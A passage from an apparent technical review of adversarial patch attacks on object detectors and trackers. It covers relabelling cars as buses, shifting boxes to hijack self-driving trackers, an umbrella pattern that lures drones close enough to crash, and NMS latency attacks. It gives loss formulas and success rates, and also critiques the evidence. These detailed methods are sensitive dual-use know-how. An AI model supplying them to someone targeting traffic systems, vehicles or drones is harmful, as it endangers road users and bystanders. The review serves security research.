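| Patch lowers "car" but doesn't raise "bus" | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.08 | Nothing |
| Patch switches both | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.70 | One bus |

Without the patch, NMS deletes box B because box A is a higher-scoring "car" box in the same place. Once the patch makes A a "bus" box, NMS keeps B, because it compares only boxes of the same class. The detector then reports one vehicle as both a bus and a car, a double detection. An attacker therefore has to target the candidates before NMS, including those that never reach the output for a clean image, and the safest approach is to raise the "bus" score of all of them.

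Detectors also differ in how they score the classes for a single box. In Faster R-CNN the class probabilities add up to 1, so a "bus" probability of 0.7 limits "car" to 0.3 at most. YOLOv3 and its successors score each class independently, so one box can score 0.8 for both. An attack on these detectors therefore has to lower the "car" score as well as raise the "bus" score.

### Stop signs reported as people

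Chen and colleagues relabelled a physical object in 2018 with ShapeShifter, their attack on Faster R-CNN. A two-stage detector may classify a single sign through many region proposals, any of which can keep the old label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, suggest that this redundancy may neutralise adversarial patterns. ShapeShifter deals with it by averaging the loss over the proposals:

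$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x, \tanh x'),\, y'\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert \tanh x' - x_o \rVert^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of proposals, $L_i$ is the classification loss of proposal $i$ for the attacker's class $y'$, and $M_t$ transforms the sign and pastes it onto a background $x$. The tanh function keeps the colours in the valid range. The last term penalises differences from a real stop sign $x_o$, and $c$ sets the weight of that penalty. Chen and colleagues changed only the red area so that people could still read the white letters.

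Each printed sign was photographed from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the sign designed to be detected as a person, "person" had the highest score in 13 photographs (87%). For the one designed to be detected as a sports ball, the chosen class had the highest score in only 6 (40%). In eight of the other nine, the top class was "cake", so the attack had removed the original label without producing the chosen one.

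These rates depend on the threshold of 0.3, which makes relabelling easier to achieve than the default of 0.5 because a weak "person" box counts as a success. By the scores Chen and colleagues published, a threshold of 0.5 would leave 9 successes out of 15 for "person" and 5 for "sports ball". They present the lower threshold as a stricter test of their attack, which is true for hiding, where a weak "stop sign" box counts against the attacker.

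In the drive-by tests, the altered stop signs lost their correct label more often than they gained the intended one. Chen and colleagues put each altered sign next to a real one in a parking lot and filmed both from a car approaching at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected the sign meant to look like a person as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, as a person in 190, and not at all in 214. It never detected the sign meant to look like a sports ball as a stop sign, but it reported a ball in only 161 of 445 frames. They designed another sign to get any wrong label, but Faster R-CNN didn't detect it at all in 361 of 367 frames.

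Some of these successes are not quite relabelling either. Chen and colleagues remark that the sports-ball sign looks as if someone had painted a ball on its upper right part, and that Faster R-CNN detected this part as a ball. This is closer to hiding the sign and adding a phantom ball than to giving the sign a new label.

The signs worked poorly on most other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven more on the same 15 photographs and counted how often each still reported a stop sign. Four of the seven did so in at least 11 photographs of the "person" sign. They may or may not have reported a person as well, since the count didn't include that. The detector under attack reported a stop sign in three photographs, but "stop sign" had the highest score in only one of them, so some of these were double detections.

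### One patch for any car

ShapeShifter needs a whole new sign for each attack. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) instead made a single patch that can go on the hood of any car and makes YOLO report the car as a bus. Their target is a traffic camera whose detections help control the lights, so a driver might gain from passing as a bus. They assume the attacker has a few minutes of video from the camera, or from one with a similar view, and knows that the detector is one of several common models.

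Shapira and colleagues' advance is a patch that covers part of an existing object and works on many different cars as they move through the scene. They call this the first targeted misclassification attack on a detector with the patch on the target object, which is true only in a narrow sense. Four years earlier, ShapeShifter, by Chen and colleagues, had made a detector report a physical object as another chosen class, and the abstract of a paper by Eykholt and colleagues from that same year mentions objects that detectors mislabel. Shapira and colleagues distinguish their attack from ShapeShifter because ShapeShifter creates a new object to carry the pattern.

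At each optimisation step, their software finds the cars in a clean video frame and pastes the patch onto each hood. It skips cars that are very small or that the edge of the frame cuts off. An earlier method for hiding people had pasted the patch in the centre of the bounding box, which on a car is usually the windscreen. The hood is also off-centre when a car is close to the camera and near the side of the frame, because the camera then sees the car's flank. Shapira and colleagues therefore shift the patch:

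$$x_{proj} = x + \alpha\,\big(y \cdot \max(x, 1-x)\big)^2 (x - 0.5), \qquad y_{proj} = y + \beta\, y^2 (y - 0.5)$$

The centre of the car's box is at $(x, y)$, with both coordinates running from 0 to 1 and $y$ increasing towards the bottom of the frame. For two of the three videos, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$. In a frame 1,000 pixels wide, these values move the patch outwards by 32 pixels on a nearby car at $x = 0.9$, $y = 0.7$, but by only 3 pixels on a distant car at $x = 0.9$, $y = 0.2$. The vertical formula moves the patch down on near cars and slightly up on far ones. If a box is centred in the lowest fifth of the frame, the formula puts the patch below the bottom edge, though the rule about cut-off cars may have excluded most such cars.

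### Which boxes enter the loss

As the patch changes, a candidate labeled "car" may become "truck" or "bus". If the loss covered only candidates labeled "car", it would drop each one as soon as its label changed, even if the new label was not the one the attacker wanted. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by choosing candidates by position. For each car detected in the clean frame, they take all candidates in the patched frame, before NMS, whose IoU with the clean box is at least 0.45. They use the same threshold for NMS, so the selection covers the boxes that NMS would normally reduce to one detection.

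Call the selected candidates $R$, and those among them whose top class is still "car" $K$. With $s$ for a class score, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\lambda_1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} -\log(1 - s_{k,\text{car}}) \;+\; \frac{1-\lambda_1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} -\log s_{k,\text{bus}} \;+\; \lambda_2\, \ell_{TV}$$

The first sum falls as the "car" scores fall, and the second falls as the "bus" scores rise. The last term is lower for smooth colour transitions, which printers reproduce better.

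Shapira and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2, which gives the "bus" sum four times the weight of the "car" sum. For a candidate with a "car" score of 0.9 and a "bus" score of 0.05, the "car" part adds 0.46 to the loss and the "bus" part adds 2.40. The "bus" score has to rise before the "car" score falls, because a candidate leaves the optimisation once all its scores are below the confidence threshold. Otherwise the attack would end up hiding the car. The loss doesn't reward an accurate box or high objectness, so the box survives only because the loss doesn't reward damaging it either.

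A patch optimised on candidates selected by position switched the label of 94.6% of cars, with 12.2% double detections. A patch optimised only on candidates that the detector labelled as cars switched 55.3%, with 42.6% double detections. This is probably because the second method drops a candidate as soon as its "bus" score narrowly exceeds its "car" score. The optimisation then stops widening the gap, so a small change in the scene can reverse the label.

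### How often the label switched

The digital tests used three videos from road cameras and YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5. Patches optimised on one of the two longer videos switched the labels of 88.0% to 94.6% of cars, including cars in videos from other cameras. A patch of random colours switched 4.2%, 13.3% and 6.9% in the three videos. The largest test contains 1,084 car detections in 500 frames but far fewer different cars, because each car counts once in every frame where it appears. A patch with "truck" as the target switched 88.9%. Shapira and colleagues name emergency vehicles as another possible target but did not test this.

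For each test, Shapira and colleagues report the share of cars whose label switched to "bus" and the share that the detector reports as both car and bus. For the best patch these are 94.6% and 12.2%, which add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of the cars must be in both groups. In one transfer test, though, the switched share is 40.3% and the double share is 61.3%, so some cars detected as both did not count as switched. Perhaps a car counts as switched when its highest-scoring box is labelled "bus", whether or not a "car" box remains.

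The published figures still limit how often a car could have been reported only as a bus, which is the cleaner result. The rate is at least 94.6 − 12.2 = 82.4% and at most 94.6 − 6.8 = 87.8%. For the patch made without selection by position, the same calculation gives a range of 12.7% to 55.3%.

### The physical test used toy cars

For the physical experiments, Shapira and colleagues printed the patch on paper, put it on the hoods of two remote-controlled toy cars, one red and one white, and drove them towards a camera. Each video lasted three or four seconds and had about 80 frames. The detector switched the label in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a printed patch of random colours. The adversarial patch also produced 7.5% double detections.

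The paper attributes the slight improvement over the digital tests to the accurate placement of a real patch. A single toy approaching a camera may also be an easier target than traffic at many distances. The paper links to a demonstration on a real car but gives no success rate for it, so there is no measurement of how well the patch works on a full-sized hood, in sunlight and at the distance of a real traffic camera.

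Moving the patch mainly increased the number of double detections. On the door, filmed from the side, the patch switched the label in 94.2% of cases, nearly as many as on the hood, but the detector reported both classes in 33.3% of cases, so it can have reported a bus alone in at most 66.7%. On the trunk, the patch switched the label in 83% of cases, and the detector reported both classes in 20.8%. Squeezing the patch into a narrow rectangle reduced the switched share to 72.6%. A patch optimised with the older method of placing it in the centre of the box switched the label in only 68.6% of cases on the toy hoods.

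### What happens on another detector

The table gives the switched share and the double share, in per cent, for cars in the same digital video.

| Tested on | Random colours | Patch made on YOLOv3 | Patch made on YOLOv4 | Patch made on YOLOv5s | Patch made on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1 / 40.6 | 90.5 / 14.4 | 23.1 / 60.0 | 9.7 / 31.2 | 77.8 / 25.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 3.2 / 0 | 42.5 / 27.6 | 88.0 / 12.3 | 10.4 / 43.0 | 87.6 / 30.7 |
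| YOLOv5s | 4.2 / 7.1 | 40.3 / 61.3 | 19.7 / 41.1 | 94.6 / 12.2 | 86.3 / 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5 / 14.5 | 40.3 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 45.2 | 47.8 / 46.7 | 56.9 / 45.3 |

A patch made on one detector switched the labels of 9.7% to 47.8% of cars on another. Similarity of design doesn't predict how well a patch transfers, since the YOLOv5s patch did far better on the two-stage Faster R-CNN than on the other YOLO versions. In seven of the nine transfer tests, switched labels were outnumbered by double detections, in which the detector adds a "bus" box but keeps the "car" box. Double detections could still help an attacker if the traffic system gives priority to anything reported as a bus.

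With YOLOv3, even the random patch led to double detections for 40.6% of cars, more than the YOLOv5s patch did. Shapira and colleagues give no rates for cars without a patch, so YOLOv3 may confuse cars and buses in this video even without one.

Optimising one patch on all three YOLO versions raised the switched share on YOLOv3 from 9.7% to 77.8%, but YOLOv3 was then one of the models used to make the patch, so the rise isn't evidence of better transfer. On Faster R-CNN, which wasn't used to make the patch, the share rose only from 47.8% to 56.9%. For a patch made on two YOLO versions, the share was 29.7% on YOLOv3, 88% on YOLOv4 and 85.6% on YOLOv5s. The paper lists those two versions as YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, but the scores suggest they were YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s. If that is a misprint, 29.7% is the better estimate of how well an ensemble patch transfers to an unseen YOLO version. The paper's conclusion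 that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact model is therefore best supported when the target is in the ensemble.

### Hiding and relabelling with the same patch

Comparisons between hiding and relabelling usually involve different patches, objects and test conditions. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one patch to do both to the same stop sign. Like TPatch, the patch needs a trigger, in this case coloured light from a flashlight, and it has no effect in ordinary light. One colour makes the detector miss the sign, and another makes it report a traffic light.

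The table gives the success rates in per cent. A success also requires that the patch does nothing without the coloured light.

| Test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, digital | 91.8 | 75.4 | 85.1 |
| Hiding, digital | 95.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Relabelling, printed patch | 60.2 | 58.8 | 69.2 |
| Hiding, printed patch | 98.9 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

The success rate of relabelling fell by 16 to 32 points from the digital to the printed test, while that of hiding rose by a few. Blur, noise and wrong colours tend to lower a detector's scores, which helps to hide an object but not to raise the score of one particular class. When a small vehicle drove towards the sign at 18 km/h, relabelling succeeded in 46% to 72% of cases, depending on the detector and the distance, and hiding in 75% to 88%.

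The two attacks use different colours of light, so the comparison is not perfect. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the printed patch did worse partly because the real light differed in colour from the simulated one, and they had little control over its strength. Relabelling failed when the light was too bright. The flashlight may explain some of the gap between the two attacks.

### A new label in the wrong place

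A wrong label can come from a phantom on a hidden object, as with the sports-ball sign. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, met the same problem when they tried to make a detector label red traffic lights as green by placing a patch under the light. The patch does not touch the light, so it has to change the light's box from outside. It is easier to get a "green" detection by drawing something like a green light on the patch itself.

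Their loss tries to prevent this:

$$L = \alpha L_{cls} + \beta L_{bbox} + \gamma L_{tv} + \delta L_{green}$$

$L_{cls}$ rewards the new class, $L_{bbox}$ rewards a box that still fits the real light, $L_{tv}$ keeps the colours smooth, and $L_{green}$ penalises green areas on the patch. In the digital tests on standard datasets, where the lights are small, $L_{cls}$ and $L_{tv}$ were enough to produce stable label switches.

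For the printed tests, Pavlitska and colleagues used a mobile traffic light of the kind used at construction sites, which appeared much larger in the image. A patch made with the box term worked digitally, but once printed, it stopped YOLOv7 from detecting the red light without producing a green one. To see why, the team mapped which parts of the image contributed most to the "green" output. Adding the box term removed the strongest area, which had been at the top of the patch. The term had thus prevented the phantom green light, leaving only the hiding effect. The team judged these tests by eye and gives no success rates. In a complete research vehicle, the detector labelled red lights as green in some conditions, but not consistently.

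Another patch was meant to turn red arrows into green ones. It also changed the labels of other green arrows, because the symbols look alike. A universal patch raises the score of its target class wherever it can, so it may relabel objects the attacker meant to leave alone.

### Class names supplied as text

The detectors described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors such as YOLO-World and Grounding DINO instead take the class names as text, for example "car. bus. person." They turn each image region and each name into a list of numbers, and score each name by how similar its list is to the region's. To switch a car's label to "bus", a patch would have to make the car's region less similar to "car" and more similar to "bus".

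Patches can influence these scores. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) optimised patches to lower the similarity to "person" and pasted them onto people. They counted only images in which the detector still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch. The attack succeeded in 18.2% of these images on YOLO-World and in 63.6% and 54.9% on two sizes of Grounding DINO. Their loss did not reward any other class, so the experiment tested hiding people rather than relabelling them. No one seems to have tested whether an optimised patch alone can make such a detector give an object a chosen wrong label.

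The closest published attack uses a patch but also tampers with the detector. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) consider a user who pays an outside party to adapt Grounding DINO to a small dataset. That party adds a few trainable inputs to the image and text parts of the model and trains them so that the model works normally on clean images but outputs a chosen class wherever a trigger patch appears. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. The trigger is a tenth of the object's width and height.

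In a vehicle dataset with "bus" as the target label, the detector drew a "bus" box on 79% of the non-bus vehicles carrying the trigger. A plain checkerboard trigger still gave 48%, so much of the effect comes from the altered model rather than the pattern. The rate also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. When Raj and Arora changed it from "Bus" to "Buses", the rate was 71%. It was 49% with "Omnibus" and 4% with "A Bus". They suspect that the training overfitted to the word "Bus" and that varying the prompt would fix this.

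The attack's success rate counts any object that gets a box of the target class, even if the object also keeps a box with its true label. On a mushroom dataset, the success rate was 100%, but mAP fell only from 90.2 to 82.3. If the true labels had disappeared, every class except the target would have scored zero, and with at least two classes mAP could not have exceeded 50. Many mushrooms must therefore have kept a correctly labeled box as well as the wrong one.

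Printed words may also fool text-based detectors, a much simpler attack because it needs no optimisation and no access to the detector's weights. CLIP, the picture-and-text model that DiffSign uses, tends to read words in the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts the original finding that CLIP classifies an object as whatever a handwritten label on it says. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports a similar weakness in RegionCLIP, a detector built on the same idea, when text was pasted into the boxes of objects in COCO images. In part of the test, RegionCLIP was given the correct boxes and only had to name what was in them, so its errors there were purely in labelling.

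## Can a patch move or resize a bounding box?

In a box-shifting attack, the detector still reports a car with a high score but draws the box to one side of it or at the wrong size. A label-switch attack instead changes the car's class and leaves its box in place. Few researchers have tried box-shifting with patches. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) describes existing patch attacks as targeting only the part of the detector that assigns classes. DPatch is an exception, since its loss also covers the box coordinates, but its target box surrounds the patch rather than a real object.

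### Pushing the coordinates

An attacker can either push a box's position and size away from the correct values or pull them towards a chosen false box.

Li's group used the first approach in its faint background rectangles, and Li and colleagues point out that it can work even when the detector classifies everything correctly. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, push in one direction only. Their loss is

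$$L_{loc} = \sum_i w_i\, R_x(b_i)$$

where $R_x(b_i)$ is the horizontal offset of box $b_i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the IoU of that box with the real object. Lowering the loss makes the offsets negative, which moves the boxes to the left. The boxes that fit the object best have the largest weights, because they are the most likely to survive NMS.

For the second approach, the attacker needs a target box $B_t$. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, lower this loss over the set $B_f$ of candidates they want to move:

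$$L_r = \frac{1}{|B_f|}\sum_{c \in B_f}\Big[-\log \text{IoU}(c, B_t) + \beta\,\lVert \text{center}(c) - \text{center}(B_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is 0.69 at an IoU of 0.5 and falls to 0.22 at an IoU of 0.8. When the boxes don't overlap, it gives no direction, but the second term, the squared distance between their centres, still gives one.

Some attacks change the size or shape of boxes as a secondary goal. *Attack Anything* (2024) mainly aims to hide objects, but it also shrinks the boxes of any that are still detected by lowering the sum of all box widths and heights, weighted by each box's confidence. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* distorts the shape of boxes to strengthen its attack on the predicted class.

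An attack counts as a shift only if the moved box keeps its class and a score above the threshold. If the score drops below the threshold, the attack has hidden the object, and if the class changes, it has relabelled it. The moved box also has to replace the correct boxes on the same object. If it scores higher than they do and has moved only a little, NMS deletes them. If it has moved further (more than about 38% of the box's width at an NMS overlap limit of 0.45), NMS keeps both the moved box and a correct one, and the detector reports the object twice unless the patch also suppresses the correct boxes.

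### A shift of one third still counts as correct

Suppose a box of width $w$ and height $h$ fits an object perfectly, and a patch moves it sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width. The old and new boxes share an area of $(1-s)wh$. Together they cover $2wh - (1-s)wh = (1+s)wh$, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

At the usual IoU cut-off of 0.5, a detection still counts as correct if its box has shifted by up to a third of its width. A patch could therefore move every box in a test set that far without changing the mAP.

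Moving a box sideways by 18% of its width and vertically by 18% of its height lowers its IoU to about 0.5. A box that shrinks inside the original has an IoU equal to the share of the area it keeps, so it can lose half its area and still meet a 0.5 threshold.

A stricter cut-off $T$ allows a sideways shift of up to $(1-T)/(1+T)$ of the box's width, which is one seventh for $T = 0.75$. COCO's main score averages over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so smaller shifts can lower it. If every box moves sideways by a fifth of its width, the IoU is 0.67, which passes only four of the ten cut-offs. A perfect detector's score would drop from 100 to 40, but a detector that missed many objects could get the same score.

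### From pixels to metres

A car seen from behind is about 1.8 metres wide, so shifting its box sideways by one third of the box's width makes the car appear 0.6 metres to the side of its true position. This holds at any distance because the box and the shift shrink in proportion in the image as the car gets farther away.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that wrongly places the bus ahead of it in the left lane, drives on and hits it. If a lane is 3.5 metres wide and a bus 2.5 metres, the box would have to move by 1.4 times its own width and would no longer overlap the bus. In their published example, a digital patch on a frame from a driving video, the shifted box has an IoU of 40.63% with the real object. If the box only moved sideways, that is a shift of 42% of its width, or about 0.76 metres for a car.

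A change of size affects the estimated distance. In a simple camera model, which Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, use for drones, the distance is

$$d = \frac{f \cdot s}{p}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $s$ here is the object's real size and $p$ is its size in the image. A box that keeps half its area has sides 71% as long as before. A system that estimates distance from the size of the box would then place a car 28 metres away when it is really at 20, although the box still counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.5.

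### Changing a few pixels along the outline

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest measurement of shifted boxes, using a digital attack called Adversarial Semantic Contours rather than a printed patch. For each of 1,000 people in COCO images, they changed fewer than 5% of the pixels in the person's area, mostly along the outline, to make the IoU between the detector's box and the person as low as possible. They also tested other patterns of the same area, including a single square patch on the person.

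The score is complete IoU, which is ordinary IoU minus penalties for a displaced centre and a wrong shape. The table gives its average for five of the nine detectors. The last column shows results when the attack can also move the changed pixels to better places around the outline.

| Detector | No attack | Square patch | Fixed outline | Adjusted outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
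| YOLOX | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mask R-CNN with a transformer | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| DETR | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method moves boxes farther from the correct position than the alternatives do. Their scores don't establish this, because they count a missing detection as 0, the same as a box that has moved completely off the person. For example, the square patch's effect on Faster R-CNN could come entirely from the detector missing 19% of the people while every other box stayed in place. In their separate hiding test, a square patch of this size reduced the share of people detected from 98.3% to 85.0%, so the detector probably missed some people here too. The paper doesn't report how many boxes remained or how far they moved on average, which would be needed to test the conclusion.

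### How a short shift can steal a track

A displaced box can do more damage in video than in a still image, because a tracker uses it to predict where the object is going. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) call this attack "tracker hijacking" in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*.

The attacked tracker stores a position and a velocity for every object. For each new frame, it predicts where the object's box should be and matches the prediction to the detected box that overlaps it most. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, then updates the position and velocity. To guard against the detector's mistakes, the tracker starts a new track only after the detector finds an object in $H$ frames, and deletes a track only after $R$ frames without a match. At 30 frames per second, the recommended values are $H = 6$ (0.2 seconds) and $R = 60$ (2 seconds).

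These settings make it difficult to hide an object from the tracker. If a patch hides a car for half a second, the tracker keeps moving the car's track at the last estimated velocity. A shifted box, however, corrupts that velocity estimate.

Suppose a car's box is 90 pixels wide and stays in the same place in the image, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. In one frame, the patch moves the box 30 pixels to the left, a third of its width. The IoU is then 0.5, so the tracker accepts the match. If the filter gives full weight to the detector's output, it estimates that the car is moving left at 30 pixels per frame and predicts a position 60 pixels from the real one. The attack then stops and the correct box returns, but its IoU with the prediction is only 0.2, so the tracker treats the car as a new object and ignores it for the next six frames. Meanwhile, the old track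 drifts left for up to two seconds with no car in it.

If the tracker's filter moves its estimate only halfway to the shifted box, it places the car 15 pixels off and gives it a velocity of 15 pixels per frame. The next prediction is then 30 pixels off, which is still close enough for the correct box to match it, so the track recovers. The attacker therefore has to shift the box in at least one more frame.

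Jia and colleagues describe two uses for such a patch. A patch on a parked car could make the car's track appear to move into the road, causing an emergency stop. A patch on a car ahead could move that car's track out of the lane, and the vehicle behind might fail to brake.

### Frames needed, and a hidden assumption

The team chose 20 suitable clips from 100 random ones in a driving dataset and digitally added patches to the back of one car in each. The detector was YOLOv3. An attack counted as successful if the real car no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended.

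On average, hijacking took two to three consecutive frames. A single frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much noise the filter expected in the detections. With three frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. The hiding attack was certain to delete the track only if it worked in 60 frames in a row.

Jia and colleagues translate this into a required success rate of more than 98% per frame, since 59/60 is 98.3%. If failures are independent, that understates the difficulty, because a 98.3% rate gives only about a 36% chance of 60 successes in a row. In real videos, failures tend to cluster, which makes long runs of successes more likely.

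Hijacking has less of an advantage with smaller values of $R$ and $H$, which Jia and colleagues say deployed systems usually use. They also tested $R = 5$ and $H = 2$. With those values, hiding the car for five frames is enough to delete its track, and a hijacked track lasts only a sixth of a second without a match.

The rate of nearly 100% also assumes that the patch has already fooled the detector in all three frames, so it mostly measures the weakness of the tracker. Producing the shifted box is a separate problem. In the first version of the paper, from 2019, Jia and colleagues give a loss that can be shortened to

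$$L = \sum_i \big[C_i^2 - E_i\big] + \lambda \sum_i \big[(1-C_i)^2 + E_i + D_i\big]$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $E_i$ is small when the box has the class "car", and $D_i$ measures how far its position and size are from those of the false box. The first sum is meant to erase the real box and the second to create the false one. As printed, though, both cover the same boxes, so one lowers the confidence that the other raises. The two confidence terms balance at $C = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.91 for $\lambda = 10$.

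Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran this attack for comparison with ControlLoc. The box disappeared when $\lambda$ was small. When $\lambda$ was large, the box barely changed or several boxes appeared. In their tests with the tracker from Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, the earlier attack succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on YOLOX.

### ControlLoc alternates between score and position

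ControlLoc avoids the conflict by never lowering both losses in the same step:

1. It moves a copy of the real box in the desired direction until the IoU would fall below the tracker's matching threshold. The last position before that becomes the target box.
2. It separates the candidates it will move to the target from those it has to erase.
3. While the false box is missing from the detector's output or the real box is still there, it changes only the scores.
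4. Once the output contains the false box and not the real one, it changes only the position and size, using the loss $L_r$ given above. If the boxes revert, it goes back to the scores.

The attacker needs full access to the detector but doesn't have to know the exact tracker, because step 1 requires only a typical matching threshold.

The method also searches for where best to put the patch on the back of the car. In a test with 1,000 optimisation steps per patch, the attack succeeded in 85% of cases when the patch was in the chosen place and 20% when it was in a random one. The search tended to put the patch on the side opposite the direction of the shift.

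In digital tests with four detectors, four trackers and two driving datasets, ControlLoc hijacked the track in 98.1% of cases, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. The patch covered about 12% of the target vehicle's pixels. Each combination of detector, tracker, dataset and direction had only ten clips, so a 10-point difference between two combinations amounts to one clip and means little.

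### One sedan in a parking structure

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues printed two patches 74 cm wide, one for each direction, and put them on the back of an ordinary sedan. They filmed the car in a parking structure and on its roof, then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the video. They recorded five clips for each of eight conditions. Hijacking succeeded in 31 of the 40 clips (77.5%) and never occurred without a patch. The rate was 85% on the bright roof and 70% inside, a difference of three clips.

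In the driving tests, Apollo drove a simulated car at 20 or 40 km/h. The team fed hijacked track positions, based on the physical test, directly into the driving software, so the simulated camera did not see the patch. The car made an emergency stop or collided in 81.3% of 160 runs. The rate was 91.3% when the track moved into the car's path and 71.3% when it moved out. These rates describe what Apollo does after a hijacking, so they are not the probability that a printed patch causes a crash. The paper also highlights a 65% rate for tracks moving out of the path at 40 km/h, but its own table lists 65% at 20 km/h and 77.5% at 40 km/h.

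The physical evidence that a patch can shift a detector's box is thus very limited. It consists of 40 clips of one car at one site, tested on the same detector that the team used to make the patches. The evidence for phantom signs is much stronger, and includes posters filmed at up to 30 metres, recordings from moving cars, tests on several detectors and the displays of two production cars. Four groups have tested printed patterns meant to cause wrong labels, with mixed results. More recent work on shifting boxes has not supplied the missing evidence for cars. *PapMOT* (2025) reports physical patch attacks on software that tracks several pedestrians, but leaves driving scenes to future work.

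### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

The most direct physical test of a resized box involves drones that follow a person. These drones use a single-object tracker, which is given a picture of its target at the start and then searches for it in every new frame. A tracker is a different kind of model from a detector, so a successful attack on one doesn't show that a detector's boxes are equally easy to resize. Physical attacks on such trackers go back at least to *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno, 2019), which describes posters that make a tracker lose a person walking past.

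A drone that follows a person keeps its distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. Xie and colleagues exploit this with a pattern printed on an umbrella. When the person points the open umbrella at the drone, the tracker draws a small box inside the umbrella, so the drone approaches. They optimize the pattern for high confidence as well as the right box, because the drone's control software responds only to high-confidence results.

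The drone stops approaching when the small box has grown to the size that the person's box had at the start. This happens at a distance of

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and $r$ is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella, both measured as lengths. If the umbrella is 0.6 times as tall as the person and the box covers a quarter of the umbrella's height, a drone that starts 10 metres away comes to within 1.5 metres.

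The pattern has to keep working as the umbrella grows in the image, so the optimisation simulates the whole approach by rendering the umbrella at shorter and shorter distances and setting a target box for each.

Xie and colleagues built their own drone, so they knew its tracking model. They report that in 100% of test flights, the umbrella drew the drone close enough to be captured, attacked through its sensors or made to crash. They also tested three commercial drones without access to their software: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. The umbrella drew these closer too, and in the demonstrations they were captured or crashed.

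## How do thousands of phantom boxes slow a detector down?

A latency attack pushes thousands of candidate boxes over the confidence threshold, because NMS takes longer when it receives more boxes. The neural network that runs before NMS does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, so NMS is the part of the detector that an attacker can slow down. The extra boxes can be almost anywhere in the image, whereas an attack that moves or relabels a box has to control one particular detection.

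### From 5,050 comparisons to 180 million

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, divide NMS into four steps:

1. Discard every candidate whose score is below the threshold. This takes one check per candidate.
2. Sort the remaining $n$ boxes by score, which takes about $n \log n$ operations.
3. Compute the IoU of every pair of boxes.
4. Go down the sorted list and delete the duplicates.

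The third step is the expensive one, because the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Increasing the number of boxes 188-fold, from 101 to 19,000, increases the number of pairs almost 36,000-fold, from 5,050 to about 180 million. Sorting 19,000 boxes takes only about 270,000 operations.

The number of candidate boxes the network outputs limits the number of pairs. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 outputs 25,200 candidates, which make at most 318 million pairs. YOLOv8 outputs a third as many candidates (8,400), which make at most 35 million pairs, about a ninth of YOLOv5's maximum.

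### Why the delay is much smaller

Groundswell, a 2026 attack that Xia, Gao and Shi present in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, raised the average number of boxes entering NMS on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000. NMS time rose from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds (18 times as long), and total time per image rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds (2.7 times as long). The paper's text reports a more than 300-fold increase in boxes and a 250% increase in time, but its own table gives the smaller figures above, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out.

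The total grows slowly because most of the 15.2 milliseconds goes to the network, which takes no longer under attack. NMS itself grows more slowly than the number of pairs because a graphics processor (GPU) computes thousands of overlaps at once, and because starting the computation takes a fixed time however few boxes there are. Chen and colleagues approximate the result as

$$T \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \le N \\ \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

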